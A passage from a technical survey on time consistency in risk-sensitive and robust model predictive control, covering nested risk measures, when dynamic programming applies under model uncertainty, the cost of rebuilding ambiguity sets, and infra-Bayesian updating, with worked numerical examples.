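where each ρ is a coherent risk measure that looks one step ahead. Every objective of this form is time consistent, and under weak assumptions no other form is. They prove stability for a linear system whose matrices switch at random among finitely many known values, and they compute the input by convex optimisation. A later version of this work, *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017), calls time consistency arguably desirable for automatic controllers, whereas human behaviour may or may not show it.

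Nesting can make a controller much more cautious. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs only if two independent faults happen in successive steps, each with probability 10 per cent. The loss has a probability of 1 per cent, so its CVaR at the 10 per cent level is 10. The nested CVaR is 100, because the worst 10 per cent of cases after the first fault all lead to the loss, and the first fault makes up the worst 10 per cent of cases at the previous step.

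### Which objectives dynamic programming allows

Dynamic programming works backwards from the future, storing a single value for each state. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) examines which attitudes to model uncertainty allow this. It treats the transition probabilities as random, so a policy has a different expected discounted return under each possible model, and a risk measure combines these returns into one number. Dynamic programming works if applying the same risk measure one step at a time gives the correct value of every state.

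Their main theorem assumes that the risk measure is not constant and has two properties:

- It is law-invariant, which means that it depends only on the probability distribution of the returns.
- It is monotone, so a return that is at least as high under every model never receives a lower value.

Dynamic programming must also work for every problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that the transition probabilities of different states are independent and the possible returns form an interval. The table shows which objectives meet these requirements.

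| Objective | One unknown model throughout | New model drawn at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (robust) | Yes | Yes |
| Best case (optimistic) | Yes | Yes |
| Average (risk-neutral) | No | Yes |
| CVaR or a percentile | No | No |

The result is the same whether dynamic programming has to give the value of every fixed policy or only the optimal value.

An example shows why the average fails for a fixed model. A machine earns 1 unit in every step that it runs. After each step it keeps running with probability X and otherwise stops for good. X is uniform between 0 and 1, and each step of delay halves the value of earnings. If X is fixed, the average value of a running machine is 2 log 2, or 1.386. Dynamic programming would require this to equal 1 + ½ × 0.5 × 1.386, which is 1.347. The two differ because a machine that has survived a step probably has a high X, and a single value for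 "running" leaves this information out. If X is drawn again at every step, survival gives no information about later values of X, and both calculations give 1.333.

CVaR fails for another reason. Benyamine and colleagues prove that dynamic programming requires the risk of a sum of independent returns to equal the sum of their risks, and risk to scale with the size of the return. The average of many independent copies of a return must then be as risky as one copy. CVaR violates this because averaging makes bad outcomes milder. The worst case satisfies it because the worst possible average equals the worst possible value of a single copy. If the theorem assumes a form of continuity instead of monotonicity, only the mean meets its conditions, and only when the model is new at each step.

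The theorem limits one method of computation but does not rule out good policies for other objectives. Benyamine and colleagues name several alternatives. One is to enlarge the state, as Schuurmans and Patrinos do by adding transition counts. Another is to nest the risk measures, which gives up law-invariance and makes the objective harder to interpret. An engineer can also improve a policy directly by gradient descent, although the best policy may then depend on the whole history. An MPC controller with a short horizon could instead enumerate every branch of its plan, but the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon.

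Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, nest two risk measures at every step. The inner one covers the randomness of the next state, and the outer one covers uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Each plan is internally consistent, but it assumes that the posterior will stay the same at every future step, although their algorithm later updates the posterior with new data and solves the problem again.

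Other methods also replan as they update their beliefs. The method in *Episodic Bayesian Optimal Control with Unknown Randomness Distributions* (2023) finds a complete policy, applies it for one step, updates the posterior and then finds a new policy. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a planner that shrinks its credible sets as observations arrive and replans at regular intervals.

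### When the controller rebuilds its set

Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, distinguishes two ways to obtain the next set. The controller can apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the old set, which gives the inherited set, or it can update one central estimate and build a new set around it, such as a fresh credible interval.

Yanç's main example has two states, which could be a healthy and a degraded cooler. The central estimate is a 50 per cent probability of "healthy", and the ambiguity set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A sensor reports the true condition 80 per cent of the time, and it reports "healthy". The central estimate rises to 0.8, and the ends of the inherited interval are

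0.8 × 0.3/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.632

0.8 × 0.7/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903

Suppose the controller instead builds a new interval, from 0.7 to 0.9, for the probability p that the cooler is healthy. It can leave the workload alone for a certain gain of 0.3, or raise it, which gains 1 if the cooler is healthy and loses 1 if it is degraded. Raising the workload therefore gains 2p − 1 on average. Under the inherited interval, the worst-case average is 0.263, which is less than 0.3, so the original plan was to leave the workload alone after this report. Under the new interval, the worst case is 0.4, so the controller raises the workload. Under the inherited interval, this change lowers the worst-case average gain by 0.037. Yanç calls this kind of loss the Price of Relearning.

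The reversal occurs even though each interval is reasonable on its own and the central estimate follows Bayes' rule exactly. A rectangular set would not prevent it, because rectangularity makes planning consistent only if the controller keeps updating the same set.

A rebuilt set can also be wider than the inherited one. The width of a Normal posterior's credible interval shrinks in proportion to its standard deviation, while the gaps between the means in an inherited set of Normal distributions shrink in proportion to the variance. If the variance falls to a quarter, a new credible interval is half as wide as before, but the inherited set is only a quarter as wide. In Yanç's pricing model, the wider rebuilt set makes a seller charge less, and low prices reveal less about how demand responds to price, so the uncertainty lasts longer. With orange-juice sales data from 83 stores, rebuilt sets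 were typically 1.6 to 2.2 times as wide as inherited ones. Rebuilt sets led to lower revenue in simulations based on these data, but no store tried either method.

### Consistency and a shrinking set

Bayes' rule shifts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), of every prior by the same amount. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 runs from −0.85 to 0.85 in log-odds. The sensor's report adds log 4, or 1.39, to both ends, so the width remains 1.69. The rebuilt interval is only 1.35 wide, and Bayes' rule alone can't produce this narrowing.

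Yanç proves that three properties therefore cannot hold together:

- The set contains more than one distribution.
- Every rebuilt set equals the inherited one.
- The whole set closes in on a single distribution that gives every parameter value a positive probability.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many parameter values, and that the sets are closed and bounded in log-odds and change continuously with the central estimate. It also requires that readings can shift the log-odds by arbitrarily small amounts, and that these shifts can combine to approximate any change in the log-odds. A sensor that is always 80 per cent accurate does not meet these conditions, because each report shifts the log-odds up or down by 1.39. Temperature readings with a Normal disturbance meet them if the cooler is running, because a reading halfway between the temperatures predicted for the two coolers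 favours neither.

A controller can learn the condition of a fixed cooler and stay consistent, because its belief approaches certainty. After five "healthy" reports in a row, for example, the inherited interval runs from 0.998 to 0.9996. But the theorem rules out converging on an intermediate belief such as 80 per cent.

Yanç's proposed repair moves the set with the central estimate but keeps its shape in log-odds fixed. The engineer can choose this shape by averaging the sets that the statistics would give at different times. In the example, an equal average of the two shapes gives an interval from 0.333 to 0.696 before the report and from 0.667 to 0.902 after it. After the report, raising the workload has a worst value of 0.333, which exceeds 0.3, so the original plan and the later calculation both favour raising it.

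The set's shape affects the policy, and the policy affects which situations arise, which determines where a good fit matters most. Yanç therefore chooses the shape and policy together and proves that a best combination exists under suitable conditions. The repair makes decisions consistent over time, but it doesn't guarantee that the fixed shape is large enough to contain the true model.

### Keeping the value of what did not happen

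Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI safety, changes the update instead. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a first implementation. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. Each pair assigns a return f the value λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest minimum value over the set.

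After an observation, ordinary updating discards the histories that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian update removes them from μ but adds their expected return to the offset:

new b = old b + λ × (expected return from the histories now ruled out)

The update also preserves the scale, which reflects how probable each model made the observation. A final step rescales the whole set without changing the ranking of policies.

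The infra-Bayesian calculation removes the reversal in the gamble with p = 0.4 or 0.6. It uses costs, so the worst value is the highest. After an upward move, keeping the gamble has a scaled cost of p × (1 − p) × 100 = 24. The offset for the downward branch is also 24, so the total is 48 under both models. Paying 50 now has a total cost of 50p + 24, which is at most 54, when p is 0.6. The agent therefore keeps the gamble, as it had planned. Ordinary updating accounts only for the high probability of a downward move next if p = 0.4. The infra-Bayesian calculation also accounts for the lower probability of the first upward move under p = 0.4, and for the lower expected cost under that model if the first move had been downward.

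Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on simple repeated choices. With a single distribution in its set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. Their most informative experiment had two options. One gave a reward of 1 unit 70 per cent of the time, and the other gave the same reward 30 per cent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better option also occasionally gave a loss of 1,000 units. The Bayesian agent started with a fixed probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world. The table shows the results when both agents always chose the option that currently looked best. Regret is how much less reward an agent received than one that knows the true world.

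| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did better only when the Bayesian agent's prior was severely wrong, and its caution hurt its performance in safe worlds. The experiment also did not include a robust agent that updates a set without offsets, so the benefit may come entirely from worst-case planning.

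These tests differ greatly from constrained control. The implementation handles only finitely many outcomes, and it has no state that actions change, no planning over several steps and no hard limits. An offset is useful for comparing total returns, but if the temperature rises above 10, a good result in a branch that did not happen cannot make up for it.

### What this means for a controller that replans anyway

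MPC changes its plan at every step even without an ambiguity set, so a contradiction with the old plan matters only if it leads to a worse action or invalidates a proof that relies on that plan.

Updating the original set keeps the rest of the policy feasible under hard limits, because a policy that respects a limit for every θ in the set also respects it for every θ that the readings leave possible. Rebuilding the set removes this guarantee if the new set contains a model that the old one excluded. Ning and You's check on the shifted plan guards against this, and so does the rule in Bayesian risk-averse MPC that the set may only shrink.

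Chance constraints have no such protection. Suppose the cost of 100 in the two-step gamble stands for a violated limit, and the controller accepts a violation probability of up to 50 per cent. At the start, the worst-case probability of a violation is 48 per cent, so the plan is acceptable. After either first move it is 60 per cent, which exceeds the limit. If the controller has no other option by then, the planning problem has no solution.

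Replanning can also cause a guaranteed loss. Suppose the controller can avoid the gamble by paying 49 before the first step or 50 after it. The gamble's worst expected cost is 48 at the start, so the controller waits. After the first step, the worst expected cost is 60 whatever the outcome, so the controller pays 50, which is 1 more than it could have paid at the start. A controller that never replanned would have kept the gamble, at a worst expected cost of 48. One that used the nested worst case would have accounted for the later payment and paid 49 at once. An engineer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to stop a machine for maintenance now or wait and perhaps stop it later at a higher cost.

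In many control problems the loss will be smaller. Yanç proves that it is zero if the best action under the original set beats every other by more than twice the largest change that rebuilding the set makes to any action's value. If the value varies smoothly with the input and no limit is active, the loss grows at most with the square of the discrepancy between the two evaluations. With a threshold, a slight difference between an inherited and a rebuilt set can change the input sharply. For example, with the earlier cut-off of 5 per cent for the upper probability of degradation, it can change the cooling controller's input at x = 9.5 from 3 to 1.8.

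The benefit of new data can outweigh these losses. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) simulates a controller that must grow a required amount of biomass by a fixed harvest date. Replanning every five days lowered the median cost from 1.24 to 1.14 times that of an oracle. The simulation compares replanning only with not replanning, so it does not show how much a consistent update would have added.

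Staying consistent with the earlier plan can also preserve a mistake. Mueller and colleagues found that a policy that has become almost certain of a parameter adapts slowly when that parameter changes. If a cooler may fail, an engineer may have good reason to put the degraded model back into the set, even though the new plan will then contradict the old one.
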